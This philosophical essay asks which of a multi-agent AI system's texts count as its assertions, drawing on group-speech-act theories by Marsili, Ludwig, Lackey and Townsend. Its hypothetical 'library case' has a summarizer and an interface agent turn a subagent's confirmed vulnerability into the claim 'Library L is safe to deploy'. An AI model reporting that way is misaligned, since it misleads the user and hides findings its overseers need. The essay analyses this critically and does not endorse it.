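# What counts as an assertion by a multi-agent AI system

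## What an assertion is, and how a team of AI agents produces an answer

An assertion is the act of stating that something is the case. "The shop is closed" is normally an assertion, while "Is the shop closed?" and "Close the shop!" are not. Philosophers of language have written a great deal about assertion, partly because people get much of their knowledge from what others assert, and partly because people hold one another responsible for asserting falsehoods. When one person speaks to another, it is usually clear who asserted what. It is less clear with companies, courts and governments, which philosophers commonly take to make assertions of their own. It is even less clear with a multi-agent AI system, in which several AI programs work on one question and write a good deal to one another before the person who asked receives anything. Their texts can contradict one another. Which of them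 is the system's own assertion, and what is the system (or the company behind it, if one doubts that software can assert anything) then responsible for?

### Three conditions

In *The definition of assertion* (2024), the philosopher Neri Marsili proposes that a speaker asserts a proposition p if and only if the speaker (i) utters an expression whose content is p, (ii) in doing so presents p as true, and (iii) in doing so becomes committed to p.

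Under condition (i), the asserted content is what the sentence itself expresses in its context, which may be much less than a listener could infer from it. "Utters" covers writing as well as speech. Condition (ii) is needed because a proposition on its own only describes a way the world might be, so no one has yet got anything right or wrong. Presenting the proposition as true is an act that is correct only if the world is that way.

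Many earlier definitions of assertion required only commitment to p. In response to an objection by Peter Pagin, Marsili also requires that the speaker present p as true. Suppose someone declares, "I hereby commit myself to the following proposition: Socrates never existed." The speaker has agreed to take criticism if Socrates did exist, and to defend the proposition to anyone who asks. Yet the speaker has not quite claimed that Socrates never existed, and could add "and in fact he did exist" without contradiction. In practice, a company's terms of service could likewise accept responsibility for every answer its product gives without stating any of them.

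### What the speaker is committed to

Most of the weight falls on (iii), and "commitment" is a vague word. Marsili finds two different things under it.

One is liability to sanction if the proposition is false. The idea goes back to the American philosopher C. S. Peirce, and Shapiro's *Commitment Accounts of Assertion* brings together his remarks on it. Peirce's model was the affidavit, in which a person swears to something before a magistrate and faces penalties if it is untrue, unless they have a sufficient excuse. On this view, everyday assertion works the same way, except that the penalties are unwritten and the speaker mainly risks losing a reputation for telling the truth.

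The other is a duty to give reasons, which is central to Robert Brandom's account. Someone who asserts p must justify p when a hearer appropriately challenges it, or take it back. The assertion also licenses hearers to repeat p and build on it. The speaker need not have first-hand evidence, since pointing to the person whose word they relied on can also be a proper reply. That option matters in any team whose members mostly pass on what other members found.

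A speaker can take on either half without the other. In Shapiro's example, a detective declares that he will eat his hat if Smith turns out not to be guilty. He is liable if he is wrong, and he should respond if someone produces what looks like proof of Smith's innocence. But if someone merely asks for his reasons, it is not clear that he owes any; he can say "Just wait and you'll see." In Marsili's example, a man at a staff dinner says "I bet" that two absent colleagues are in bed together, though he knows that both had other reasons to stay away. He only offered a guess, so nobody can demand that he prove it, but his colleagues can blame him for it. The reverse happens in competitive debating. A speaker who takes on Swift's thesis that eating children is commendable has to defend every premise, but it would be silly to reproach the speaker because the premises are false.

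Marsili concludes that assertoric commitment consists of both a duty to answer challenges and liability to a penalty. Shapiro finds accounts built on the duty more defensible than accounts built on liability. The difference matters little for ordinary human assertions, because the two nearly always occur together, but it might matter more for software. Anyone can ask an AI system "How do you know?" and get some sort of answer, but it is much less clear what it would mean for the system to suffer a penalty.

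Marsili also offers a practical test: whether "Is that true?" or "How do you know?" would be a legitimate challenge. If the speaker can properly dismiss the challenge with "I don't know, I was only guessing", there was no assertion. If the challenge is out of place because everyone present already accepts the answer, the speaker has still made an assertion, but has met the duty to answer it in advance. The test concerns what others may demand of the speaker, not what the speaker is thinking. Shapiro stresses that commitment accounts in general explain commitment by the norms of a social practice and not by a mental state. So one can apply the definition to a machine's output, at least provisionally, without first deciding whether the machine believes anything.

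### Implying, supposing, quoting, recording

Plenty of uses of declarative sentences fall short of assertion, and a multi-agent system is full of them.

A friend who is asked whether a restaurant is any good replies, "It was empty at eight on a Saturday." The friend implies that the restaurant is bad but asserts only that it was empty then, because that is all the sentence literally means. A minority of philosophers would call some such hints indirect assertions. Marsili suspects that this disagreement is mostly about terminology.

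Supposing something is also different from asserting it. Someone planning a journey says, "Assume the bridge is closed; then we need another forty minutes." Asking "How do you know it's closed?" would miss the point, and nobody can blame the planner if the bridge turns out to be open.

A speaker who quotes someone asserts that the person said or wrote the words, but doesn't assert the words themselves. "The mechanic wrote that the brakes are worn" is a claim about the mechanic's note. If the quotation is accurate but the brakes are fine, only the mechanic was wrong. If the speaker leaves out "the mechanic wrote that", the speaker is asserting that the brakes are worn. People who summarise other people's reports often do this without noticing.

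Someone can also record a statement without asserting it. A court stenographer who types "the light was red" asserts nothing about the light. Peirce noted that a "proposition may be stated without being asserted", and he thought such cases lack someone who takes responsibility for the proposition. Written statements can still be assertions. A witness who signs an affidavit saying the light was red is responsible for that claim, while the stenographer is responsible only for the accuracy of the transcript.

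### From a question to a report

In current AI usage, an agent is a large language model that uses tools such as a search engine in a loop, deciding after each result what to do next. *Building multi-agent systems*, by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes a multi-agent system as one in which ordinary program code coordinates several instances of such models, each with its own separate conversation. Because the conversations are separate, one agent cannot see what another has read or found. Agents therefore write a lot of text, since they can share information only through messages or shared files.

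In the simplest hierarchical arrangement, one agent, the orchestrator, divides the task, assigns the parts to subagents and collects their results. A well-documented example is Claude's Research feature, which Anthropic introduced in April 2025 in *Claude takes research to new places*. Anthropic's *How we built our multi agent research system* (June 2025) describes the design, and Willison (2025) quotes long passages from it on his weblog, in *Anthropic*.

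Suppose a user asks for all the board members of the information-technology companies in the S&P 500, an example from Anthropic's tests. The lead agent, or orchestrator, plans an approach and saves the plan to a separate memory. It did this in 2025 because it could hold only 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) in view at once, and the system truncated anything longer. It then splits the question into parts and writes each subagent a brief with an objective, an answer format, guidance on tools and sources, and the limits of the task. It starts three to five subagents at the same time. Each one searches, considers what is still missing, searches again, and then writes a short summary of what it found for the lead agent.

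The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents* explains that in the 2025 version, the lead agent had to wait for every subagent to finish. The lead agent then combined their findings into one report, and a separate citation agent added the citations.

A citation helps meet the duty to give reasons because it is in effect a ready-made answer to "How do you know?" Under that division of labour, oddly, one agent writes the claim and another supplies the answer.

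Anthropic describes this process as compression of a vast body of material into a short text. Willison quotes an internal test in which a team with Claude Opus 4 in the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents beat a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%, though such teams used about fifteen times as many tokens as a chat. Human testers noticed that early versions chose content farms, websites written to rank high in search results, over academic papers that ranked lower. This bears on who vouches for an answer, because a lead agent that reads only a subagent's condensed findings may have no easy way to tell that they rest on a poor source.

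The user sees little of this. Anthropic's help page for the feature, *Use research on Claude*, presents "Claude" as the only speaker and does not mention multiple agents. Claude conducts searches and delivers an answer, with citations so that the reader can trust "Claude's findings".

Research is still in use, and Anthropic's *Building agents* (October 2026) cites it as an example of the company's own use of subagents. But the main advice there favors single agents. In several business deployments that Anthropic compared, a single well-equipped agent frequently did better than a set of specialist subagents, often at lower cost. So not every product that uses subagents will keep them. Anthropic still recommends them for parallel work and for tasks that would otherwise give one agent too much text.

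Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programming with agents, is an example of such a system. According to its documentation as of late 2026, each subagent works in its own context and returns only a summary to the main agent. A header marks the summary as a subagent's output, and marks any instructions or claims of approval in it as lacking the user's authority. If a server error cuts off a subagent that has already written something, the main agent receives the partial text and a notice that the run failed. Claude Code stores each subagent's full transcript in a separate file, for 30 days by default.

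### Agents that talk to one another

In that arrangement, reports mostly travel upward. Claude Code also has "agent teams", in which agents write to one another as peers. Osmani's *Claude Code Swarms* dates the feature to February 2026, and Anthropic's documentation, *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, still lists it as experimental and off by default. One session acts as team lead. The others, called teammates, take jobs from a shared task list, and each has a mailbox that any other can write to directly. For a baffling bug, Anthropic suggests starting five teammates with five rival theories, having them try to disprove one another, and recording whatever consensus emerges. The lead normally combines the findings at the end.

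Two details complicate the idea that a team speaks with a single voice. When one agent messages another, Claude Code tells the recipient that the message came from another Claude session and not from the user, so a teammate cannot give consent on the user's behalf. The user can also open a conversation with any teammate without going through the lead. If a teammate tells the user one thing and the lead's synthesis contains another, both agents have spoken to the user. The two designs have also become less distinct. Osmani described ordinary subagents as unable to talk to each other, but by October 2026 subagents that Claude had named could.

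Such teams can be very large. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, reports that one lead and 999 helpers reproduced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. They claimed tasks, shared notes and logged finished work through a common database. A program checked every proof, so nobody had to take a helper's word that a step was sound. Most questions that people ask AI systems have no such checker, so the user has to rely on a person or an AI system to vouch for the answer. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) found that agents cooperate well when they treat one another as tools with defined inputs and outputs, but have trouble working together as long-lived equals without a clear hierarchy.

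### The library case

Suppose a user is thinking of using L, a software library (a package of ready-made code that programmers build into their own programs). The user asks an AI system whether L has any known unpatched vulnerability, meaning a security flaw that people know about but nobody has fixed.

The orchestrator gives the question to three subagents. Subagent A searches a public database of vulnerabilities and finds none for L. Subagent B reads the issue tracker, where the project's developers discuss bugs, and finds one confirmed, unpatched vulnerability. Subagent C starts a scan of the code, but the scan times out. The reports go to a summarizer, the agent or step that turns them into one text, which writes, "No known unpatched vulnerabilities were found." The interface agent, the agent designated to exchange messages with the user, tells the user, "Library L is safe to deploy."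 The log, the stored record of everything that passed inside the system, contains B's full report. The operator is the company that set the system up and offers it to users.

In Research, one lead agent does most of what the orchestrator and the summarizer do in this example. Separating the roles makes it easier to see where each text came from. The example doesn't depend on an unusual malfunction, since the system only condensed three reports into a sentence and then turned that sentence into advice.

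The texts differ in content. A's report is about a database and B's is about L. Both are true, so they do not contradict each other. C's scan supports no conclusion about L either way. The summary is harder to judge because it does not say who searched. It is true if it describes only the database search, but on the more natural reading it describes the whole inquiry, and then it is false because B found something. The message to the user makes a claim that is broader than the user asked for and is not about databases or searches. It only implies an answer to the user's question.

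Whether the system said something false therefore depends on which of these texts is its assertion. If it is B's report, the system told the truth, though in a place where the user was unlikely to look. If it is the summary, the system said something false on the natural reading. If it is the message, the system called a library with a confirmed vulnerability safe, which can be defended only by disputing what "safe" means. If every text counts, the system contradicted itself. If none does, nobody asserted anything false, although the user now has a false belief.

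The commitments shift in the same way. Suppose the user writes back, "How do you know?" The system could cite A's search to defend the summary, but an honest reply would also have to cite B's report, which would refute it. Or suppose the user deploys L, an attacker exploits the flaw, and the user complains to the operator. The operator can point to the log, where the system correctly recorded the vulnerability it found, and the user can point to the message that the same system wrote.

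## Speaking for a group from a recognised role

Companies and governments had a version of the library problem long before AI agents existed. Many people inside them write and speak, and outsiders need to know whose words count as the organisation's own. The usual solution is to appoint a spokesperson. Philosophers were slow to ask how this works. Schmitz and Townsend, in *Introduction to special issue of Language & Communication on 'Group Speech Acts'*, credit Justin Hughes (1984) and Antonie Meijers (2007) with the pioneering work and report little other work until recently.

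### The member nobody contradicts

Hughes's opening condition, quoted in *Group speakers* (Paterson 2019), is that a group exists, that it has an "illocutionary intention", and that someone's utterance conveys that intention. An illocutionary act is what a speaker does in saying something, such as asserting, promising or ordering. So the group must intend to assert something before a member can assert it for the group. But Hughes does not require the group to have authorised that member. It is enough that the member speaks in light of the group's intention and the group does not object.

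Ludwig, in *Proxy Assertion*, replies that this confuses speaking in a group's interests with speaking as its representative. If a resident tells the town council that her street wants slower traffic, she may be right and her neighbours may not mind, but that does not mean the street has told the council anything. In *What are Group Speech Acts?*, Ludwig (2020) discusses a real case, class-action lawsuits. In the United States, one person can sue for everyone in a similar situation, including people who have never heard of the suit. They did not authorise her, so she speaks in their interests, much as a court-appointed guardian would.

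Non-objection is an even weaker test for AI agents, because an agent's silence means little if it had no chance to object. In the library case, subagent B would have had good reason to object to "Library L is safe to deploy", but B never sees that sentence.

Paterson objects to the other half of Hughes's account, the group's intention. Suppose a union sends a negotiator with the power to accept or refuse offers. The members only learn afterwards what she said, yet when she accepts a deal, the union has accepted it. A conditional intention to accept if the employer meets the union's demands would not be enough to explain this, because people do not always act on conditional intentions. Someone who means to take an umbrella whenever rain is forecast may see the forecast and still leave it at home. The employer also has to recognise an acceptance, which is different from recognising a bargaining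 plan. Treating the negotiator's own intention as the union's does not solve the problem either, because she also has intentions of her own at the table, and we can't tell which are the union's unless we already know when she is speaking for it.

Paterson concludes that the speaker is whoever bears certain responsibilities for the speech act. This seems the better starting point for software because it doesn't require finding a shared intention among an orchestrator and its subagents. But it doesn't explain how one individual's words could make a whole group responsible. Kirk Ludwig gives the most detailed explanation based on the spokesperson's role.

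### From chess pieces to spokespersons

Ludwig starts with traffic rules, which regulate something that would exist without them. People who drive on the left in Austria are still driving. Chess, however, would not exist without its rules, and philosophers call rules like these constitutive. Ludwig thinks there is little mystery in how such rules seem to create the thing they govern. Two people who had never heard of chess could, by a fluke, push the pieces around in a pattern that broke no rule, but they would not be playing chess, because playing chess means producing such a pattern together on purpose. Any rules can be constitutive in this sense if an activity is defined as following them, as legal driving is defined by traffic laws.

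When people follow constitutive rules, doing one thing can count as doing another. For example, a judge sentences a defendant by pronouncing the sentence in the right circumstances.

The rules of chess specify how a rook moves but not which objects are rooks. Two players could use bottle caps, as long as both use the same caps for the same pieces. Ludwig says that the players "collectively accept" a cap as a rook, meaning that each intends to play with the other and their intentions assign the same roles to the same objects. They need not have discussed it. The cap now has what John Searle called a status function, which a thing can perform only because people accept it as having that function. A $20 bill, for example, can buy things only because people treat it as money.

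A status role is a status function that belongs to an agent, who has to act knowingly in the role to fulfil it. Someone who stands in for the white king on a giant chessboard has a status function but not a status role. Judges, goalkeepers and professors have status roles, and those roles presuppose that the person has accepted them. (A court can make someone a defendant without asking.)

The spokesperson's role is a status role. Members of a group could tell outsiders where it stands by taking turns reading out a statement one word at a time, but it is easier to choose one person and have an understanding with the audience that what she says in that capacity is the group's announcement. This understanding gives her sentences a status function, much like that of a signature under a power of attorney. If an authorised friend signs the closing papers for a homeowner who is abroad, the homeowner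 has sold the house.

Because the understanding is between the group and its audience, the audience has to be "in on the arrangements". According to Ludwig, the audience must understand what sort of exchange it is taking part in and know that this particular person has the authority to speak. It must also accept, along with everyone else who deals with spokespersons, that such exchanges work this way and that there is some procedure for filling the role.

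Ludwig treats press releases, website postings and notices on a board as related ways of speaking for a group, in which the authorised people usually stay out of sight. This is useful for AI because it is doubtful that a language model can act knowingly in a role, as a judge does. Even if it cannot, a company might still make statements through a chat window as it does through its website.

### Four senses of "assert"

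In March 2017, Donald Trump accused Barack Obama of tapping his phones. Obama's spokesman, Kevin Lewis, replied that neither Obama nor any White House official under him had ever ordered surveillance of any US citizen. We can report that Lewis asserted this on Obama's behalf, or that Obama asserted it through Lewis. Ludwig thinks both reports are correct, but that neither describes an assertion in the basic sense, which a person makes in their own voice. He distinguishes four senses of assertion once he includes groups. In the table, the proxy is the one who speaks for the principal.

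| Who asserts | Example | Sincere if |
|---|---|---|
| An individual, in their own voice | Obama himself denies ordering surveillance | Obama believes the denial |
| A proxy, on behalf of a principal | Lewis reads out Obama's denial | Lewis believes that Obama wants to assert this through him |
| An individual principal, through a proxy | Obama denies it through Lewis | Obama believes the denial |
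| A group, through a proxy | The Trump administration praises a package of measures through a spokesperson | The members are jointly committed to acting in accordance with it |

One reason to distinguish these is that they assign blame differently. Richard Nixon's spokesman once denied that a decision about a Mr Fitzgerald had ever come before the president. Ludwig holds that even if the spokesman thought this was false, the lie would be Nixon's. A press secretary who knowingly spreads falsehoods may not be blameless, but Nixon is the one who would have to defend the denial.

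The principal's part is to appoint the proxy and give the instructions. The principal need not do anything when the proxy speaks, and may be asleep or even dead by then. But the proxy's words take their meaning from the proxy's own situation. If Lewis had said "neither I nor any White House official under me", he would have been talking about himself. Similarly, if the interface agent in the library case had written "I found no vulnerabilities", then by Ludwig's rule "I" would refer to an agent that had not searched for anything. Users would surely take "I" to mean the service, which suggests that the interface agent is not quite a proxy like Lewis.

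"Speaking for" needs a separate sense for groups because Ludwig denies that a group is an agent. When three people lift a piano, there are three agents, and they don't make up a fourth. An individual with a spokesperson could have made the same assertion personally, but a group has no ability to assert things itself that a spokesperson could exercise for it. It can still make its members' joint commitments public.

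A group's sincerity also does not depend on what its members believe. Ludwig's example is a chess club that will meet in the library on Friday nights if the library is central, the time is convenient and the facilities are adequate. The members vote on each point separately. A third of them reject only the first point, another third only the second, and the rest only the third, so each point passes by two thirds. The club's official position is then that all three conditions are met, though no member thinks so. The club can still announce this sincerely, provided that its members will treat it as settled when they make plans for the club. Tobacco companies were insincere when they publicly denied that smoking causes cancer, because their own decisions assumed that it does.

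*Groups can speak* (2025), a doctoral thesis at the University of St Andrews, argues that anyone who takes the group itself to perform the speech act must also accept that the group has mental states. The argument does not apply to Ludwig, who accepts neither claim. His view is convenient for AI because it lets us ask what a team of agents is committed to without deciding whether the team has a mind.

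It is less clear what would correspond to the members' joint commitment. Subagents do not vote, and they have usually stopped running by the time the service sends its answer. The closest equivalent may be how the service behaves afterwards. It would closely resemble the tobacco companies if it told the user that L is safe and then, because of the flaw that B found, removed L from every program it maintains itself.

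### The spokeswoman whom everyone ignores

Jennifer Lackey, who bases her own account of group assertion on the authority to speak, thinks Ludwig makes the spokesperson depend too much on other people's attitudes. In her example, a police chief has the sole power to appoint the department's spokesperson, and for the first time he appoints a woman. Nearly everyone in the community is sexist and refuses to listen to her, and her fellow officers do not accept her in the role either.

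On Ludwig's theory, the role of spokesperson exists only if the group and its audience accept it. Here neither does, yet she is the spokesperson, because the chief had the power to appoint her and used it. So acceptance cannot be necessary. If someone doubts that she is the spokesperson, Lackey asks what would happen if the community lost its prejudice years later. On the doubter's view, her old statements would then become the department's assertions, though they were not when she made them. It seems more natural to say that she had been making assertions for the department all along and that the community had wronged her by ignoring them.

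Ludwig agrees that she is the spokesperson, but denies that acceptance is missing. The officers know that the appointment is binding, which is presumably why they resent it. Both they and the audience recognise her role but refuse to cooperate with her. The acceptance that keeps a police department in existence also comes from far more people than those in the station or at the press conference, because the department belongs to a legal system, whose laws remain in force even when some people ignore them.

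Ludwig acknowledges a limit to this reply. He imagines a village in which everyone except the woman, including the chief, refuses to accept her appointment, and they adopt a man as spokesperson by common consent. In that case, Ludwig says, she is the spokesperson "by rule" only, and the man speaks for the police. Someone on Lackey's side could answer that the village has broken its own rule. That disagreement is real, but it concerns only cases in which nobody follows the rule any more.

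I don't think one stubborn or ignorant listener counts against the arrangement, and on this reply Ludwig doesn't have to think so either. Someone can hold the role without a given listener knowing it. A visitor who doesn't know that the woman at the microphone speaks for the police won't hear her statement as the department's, but she still holds the role.

The two also disagree about what the group's own members must accept. Ludwig holds that anyone who joins an institution accepts its division of roles, whether or not they know what it is. Lackey replies with the example of a recruit who joins the police to undermine its sexist policies. She argues that if he too "accepts" them, the word means nothing. Neither account fits subagents, since the orchestrator starts them with a brief and they do not join anything. So if recognition matters for an agent system, it will mostly be recognition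 by the people who use it.

### Heard as something else

In *Group assertion and group silencing*, Townsend thinks that an account of group assertion has to include the audience because of uptake, an idea from J. L. Austin. Uptake is the audience's recognition of what the speaker is saying and what kind of speech act it is. It doesn't require belief. If someone says that there are toadstools in the forest, a hearer who understands the claim but thinks it false still gives it uptake, while one who takes it for a strange joke does not.

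Townsend's example is a 2012 case from the Inter-American Court of Human Rights. Ecuador had given an oil company a permit to explore on the land of the Kichwa people of Sarayaku, who said that the state had not properly consulted them. The court found in their favour, but Townsend is interested in how it treated their testimony. Sabino Gualinga, a spiritual leader, told the court that people live beneath the ground, where there are beautiful towns, lakes and mountains. José Gualinga, the community's president, said that everything in the forest is interconnected. The court neither accepted nor rejected these claims, but concluded that the Kichwa have a special relationship with their territory, which includes their "worldview". When an engineer described how a large oil project would affect soil and water, however, the court treated his testimony as claims about the soil and water themselves.

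Townsend argues that the Kichwa were wronged as speakers. Their authorised spokesmen said the right words with the right intentions, so on Lackey's account the group's assertions succeeded completely. Her account therefore cannot explain what went wrong, he argues.

Lackey could reply that the court understood the claims but unfairly dismissed them, failing to give the Kichwa due credit as people who know things. Townsend admits that this is possible, that the spokesmen may have meant to express their community's beliefs, and that the judgment does not record whether the community felt misheard. But he thinks his argument doesn't depend on this case. It requires only that a group could be silenced in this way, which Lackey's account implies is impossible.

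That seems right, but one can accept that the Kichwa suffered a wrong as speakers without making uptake a condition of assertion. Townsend draws on several theories of speech, which differ on what happened. On a theory like Austin's, the Kichwa did not assert anything about the forest. On Ishani Maitra's theory, which builds on Paul Grice's, they did make an assertion about the forest but failed to communicate it.

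There is also a reason not to require uptake for assertion. If it were required, a listener could release a speaker from a commitment by misunderstanding. Suppose a drug company states that its vaccine works, and a patient mistakes the statement for an advertising slogan. Surely the company still has to defend what it said. Marsili's definition gives the same result, since a speaker can present something as true, and be answerable for it, before anyone understands it.

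The court never doubted that the two men spoke for the Kichwa, but it misunderstood what kind of claim they were making. Ludwig's condition concerns whether the audience knows who speaks for the group, so it doesn't cover this mistake.

### Spokespersons nobody appointed

Audiences can also make the opposite mistake and treat an individual as speaking for a group. Townsend and Lupin (2021), in *Representation and Epistemic Violence*, collect examples from consultations under REDD+, a United Nations programme for reducing emissions from deforestation. In Uganda, non-governmental organisations were responsible for consulting local communities. They divided people into groups such as smallholder farmers, bricklayers and charcoal dealers, and invited "representatives" of each, who had no mandate from anyone. In Nigeria, the organisers invited a few villagers because they seemed typical. In both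 countries, the communities then counted as consulted, although they had said nothing.

People can be treated as speaking for a group even when they protest. Elizabeth Ganter interviewed Aboriginal civil servants in Australia whose colleagues took their remarks as the view of Aboriginal people in general. One of them, whom she calls Jay, kept telling colleagues to ask Aboriginal people themselves, and eventually he began answering with a blank face.

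These cases count against Wendy Salkin's view that someone speaks for a group, at least as an informal representative, if an audience treats them as doing so. Townsend and Lupin point out that, on that view, a government could obtain a community's consent by listening only to members willing to give it. They propose instead that the group must have authorised the speaker, the speaker must intend to speak for the group, and the audience must recognise both the authorisation and the intention. The requirement of intention means that a rock star does not speak for fans who have resolved to live by whatever she says if she does not know they exist.

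Recognition may not be strictly necessary, for the same reason as in the vaccine example. It is much clearer that recognition alone is not enough.

### What the user has to know

The recognition condition could require users to know that several agents work behind a chat window, or only that the service speaks through it.

Ludwig's account supports the weaker demand. It requires the audience to know how the exchange works and who holds the role, but not how the group arrived at its message. He allows an organisation to let a small subgroup set its policy, so the other members may not learn the policy until it is announced. It would be strange to expect outsiders to know more than the members do. People who read a notice on a company's website know that it is the company's, but they usually don't know who wrote it.

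The best case for the stronger demand comes from Townsend and Lupin, who require the audience to recognise that the speaker is speaking in a group's name and that the words bind the group rather than the speaker. Taken literally, this condition is not met when someone using Claude's Research feature believes they are talking to a single program, because they recognise neither a group nor a spokesperson.

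One can recognise a group without knowing that it is a group. A customer who receives a letter from Smith & Co. may think that Smith works alone. If the firm has forty employees, the customer is wrong about the firm but still knows whose letter it is and whom to hold to it. Likewise, a user who knows only that "this is the service's answer" knows where to send the question "How do you know?" Learning that five agents worked on the answer might change how much the user trusts it, but uptake doesn't require that knowledge.

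So the weaker demand seems right, though it still requires the user to recognise the reply as an answer. A user who took "Library L is safe to deploy" for the title of a web page that the service had found would not have recognised it as an assertion by the service.

The number of agents matters once more than one of them can reach the user, as in Claude Code's agent teams. If a teammate and the lead give different answers, knowing that the service speaks in the chat does not help, because both answers are in a chat. The user then needs to know that there are several agents and which of them, if any, has the role of speaking for the team. A label could show this, if users see and understand it.

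Suppose the operator lets users read the log, and one of them takes B's report for the service's official answer. On Townsend and Lupin's view, that user has made the same mistake as the organisers in Uganda, even though B was right about the vulnerability.

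## Speaking for a group with its authority

Subagent B found the vulnerability, but nobody gave B the job of telling the user about it. This matters on another account of group assertion, where a group makes an assertion through someone who has the authority to speak for it and speaks in that capacity. The assertion is still the group's even if the audience and the group's own members refuse to recognise that authority.

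This is Jennifer Lackey's account, which lay behind her example of the sexist police department. Lackey (2017), in *Group Assertion*, sets aside assertions that members compose together and concentrates on a more common kind, which she calls authority-based. A group G asserts a proposition p in this way if and only if p belongs to some domain (a subject area) and a spokesperson S

- (i) reasonably intends to convey the information that p through the content of an act of communication,
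- (ii) has the authority to convey information in that domain, and
- (iii) does all this in virtue of her authority as G's representative.

Clause (i) covers nods and gestures as well as sentences. The intention has to be reasonable, so Philip Morris can't tell the public its name by winking at people who have never agreed on what the winks mean.

Clause (ii) gives spokespersons some independence. In Lackey's main example, Philip Morris hires an outsider to speak for it and tells him that its official position, no matter what, is that smoking is safe. At a press conference, someone asks whether smoking causes disease X, and the spokesperson answers that it doesn't. Lackey holds that Philip Morris has now asserted this, although nobody at the company had ever heard of disease X. If the spokesperson had added that the company's favourite film was *Citizen Kane*, he would have gone outside his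 domain and spoken only for himself.

Clause (iii) is about the capacity in which someone speaks. Suppose the spokesperson tells his wife on holiday that the company ignored good evidence about the dangers of smoking. The subject is within his domain, but he is speaking as her husband, so what he says is not an assertion by the company.

This definition doesn't require the spokesperson to belong to the group. That makes the definition easier to apply to software, because an interface agent might speak for a system without being a member of any group.

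### Bad spokespersons and rogue ones

According to Lackey, a group can disown its spokesperson's statement as unauthorized only if she was "rogue", meaning that she strayed outside her domain or wasn't speaking in virtue of her authority. If she was a "bad" spokesperson, who used her authority incompetently or negligently, her assertion is still the group's, even if every member protests.

Suppose two people speak for Philip Morris at the same press conference, and both say smoking causes emphysema. One wants to expose the company. The other didn't listen properly at the board meetings and thinks this is the official view. According to Lackey, the whistleblower speaks for herself and the inattentive spokesperson speaks for Philip Morris, so the company can disavow the first statement but has to retract the second. Similarly, she says, people can disown what they said under hypnosis, but they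 have to take back what they said while drunk, and perhaps apologise.

Individuals can face the same apparent hardship as the company. Someone who hires a mediocre lawyer, for example, may end up accepting a settlement she didn't want. Lackey also points out that if a group could cancel an assertion by objecting to it, as some earlier accounts imply, a tobacco company could escape responsibility for its statements by objecting to them years later.

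An interface agent that never saw B's report looks much more like the inattentive spokesperson than the whistleblower.

### Who has to know, and who can take it back

The disease X example is meant to show that a group's assertion doesn't reduce to assertions by its members. Lackey argues that it doesn't reduce to an assertion by the spokesperson either, because a spokesperson who speaks in her role asserts nothing herself.

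Lackey's main reason for attributing the assertion to the group is that assertion has a norm. Philosophers disagree about its exact form, but many think that people should assert only what they know, or at least what they have good reason to believe. A department chair who tells the university administration about the department's hiring plans is there to report the department's view, and she can do that perfectly well while thinking the view mistaken. So the norm doesn't apply to her. But somebody is making an assertion, and Lackey concludes that it must be the department.

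Someone who asserts something represents herself as knowing it or having evidence for it. In Townsend's example, a drug company's representative describes the benefits of a new product, and the audience assumes that the company, rather than the representative, has the evidence.

Challenges go to the company as well. If a listener repeats the claim and someone asks how she knows, she can refer the question to whoever asserted it. The spokesperson may not know why the company holds its view and may need to ask. Townsend notes that the listener can still put the question to the company after that spokesperson has left.

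Townsend adds an argument from retraction. Only whoever made an assertion can retract it; a man can't retract his sister's, for example. Yet a new spokesperson can retract what her predecessor said, and often does, since the statement may be why the predecessor was replaced. This suggests that the assertion belonged to the group.

These arguments support the conclusion that the spokesperson isn't answerable for the claim better than they support the conclusion that the group is itself a speaker. Lackey infers the second from the first by elimination. Ludwig could accept what she says about challenges and still hold that the members are jointly answerable and that there is no further speaker. Like Nixon's press secretary, the chair may also be to blame if she knowingly passes on falsehoods, though one might call that complicity rather than improper assertion.

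For software, retraction is probably the most useful of these tests. The instance of the model that wrote "Library L is safe to deploy" may stop running a few seconds later. If the assertion had been that instance's own, nobody could now take it back. But a later instance could correct it, and so could a notice from the operator. (Whether this makes the operator the speaker is a separate question.)

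### Stating, implying and advising

Marsili (2023), in *Group Assertions and Group Lies*, agrees with Lackey about what authority is, but thinks that her definition needs repair.

Marsili's smaller complaint is that authority depends on more than subject area. A company might let a lawyer speak for it only at weekends, when the usual legal team is off, or only if the lawyer doesn't contradict its earlier statements. A vice dean may be able to speak for a department only when the dean is away. No list of such conditions would be complete, so Marsili would simply require that the spokesperson has the authority to say p for the group in that context.

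This is more accurate, but it creates a problem. A subject area includes false statements as well as true ones, so Lackey's bad spokesperson stays within hers when she gets something wrong. If authority can also depend on content, a company might authorise its spokespersons to say only what is true. Every false statement would then be unauthorised, so the company could never assert a falsehood. An AI operator could try to get the same result by adding one line to an agent's instructions. The best reply is probably that "say only what is true" tells a spokesperson how to use her authority and doesn't limit it. A lawyer who makes a mistake after his client told him to be accurate is a bad spokesperson, but he still speaks with the client's authority.

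Marsili's more serious objection concerns the phrase "intends to convey". People often convey things they don't assert. In his first example, a company called Nicotella discovers that the battery of its new e-cigarette can explode. The board hides the evidence and tells the marketing division to make no claims about the safety of the device, only about the smoke. The advertisements say, truthfully, that the smoke is safe. The board wants customers to conclude that the e-cigarette is safe, and Marsili argues that, on Lackey's definition, Nicotella has asserted this. He thinks that Nicotella misled its customers without lying, because it never said that the device was safe.

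Lackey could reply that her clause (i) concerns the spokesperson's intention, while Marsili appeals to the board's intention. She could also argue that if the board forbade the marketing division to make claims about the device, the division had no authority in that domain. But the objection returns if we change the example slightly, so that the marketing division has full authority over safety claims, knows about the battery, and chooses the wording itself. All three of Lackey's clauses then hold for a claim that Nicotella was careful not to make.

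In his second example, the labels on Beautella's conditioner advise customers to use it with Beautella shampoo. The company knows that the combination has no advantage and that the conditioner can work better with other companies' shampoos. The label implies that the two products work better together, but it explicitly gives only advice. Marsili concludes that Beautella asserted nothing, whereas Lackey's definition again counts the implied claim as an assertion. Her definition would also count claims implied by suggestions, hypotheses and orders, since nearly every speech act conveys some proposition.

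Deborah Tollefsen had already proposed that a group asserts p only if it is committed to the truth of p. Marsili builds on this with his own definition of individual assertion. On his version, a group G makes a proxy assertion that p if and only if a spokesperson

- (a) utters an expression with the content p, thereby presenting p as true and undertaking assertoric commitment to p on G's behalf, and
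- (b) has the authority to undertake that commitment for G, and undertakes it in virtue of that authority.

The authority to speak for a group is a power to make the group answerable for what the speaker says. Someone might have permission to pass on information to customers without having this power. A receptionist who reads out a doctor's note over the phone may be an example.

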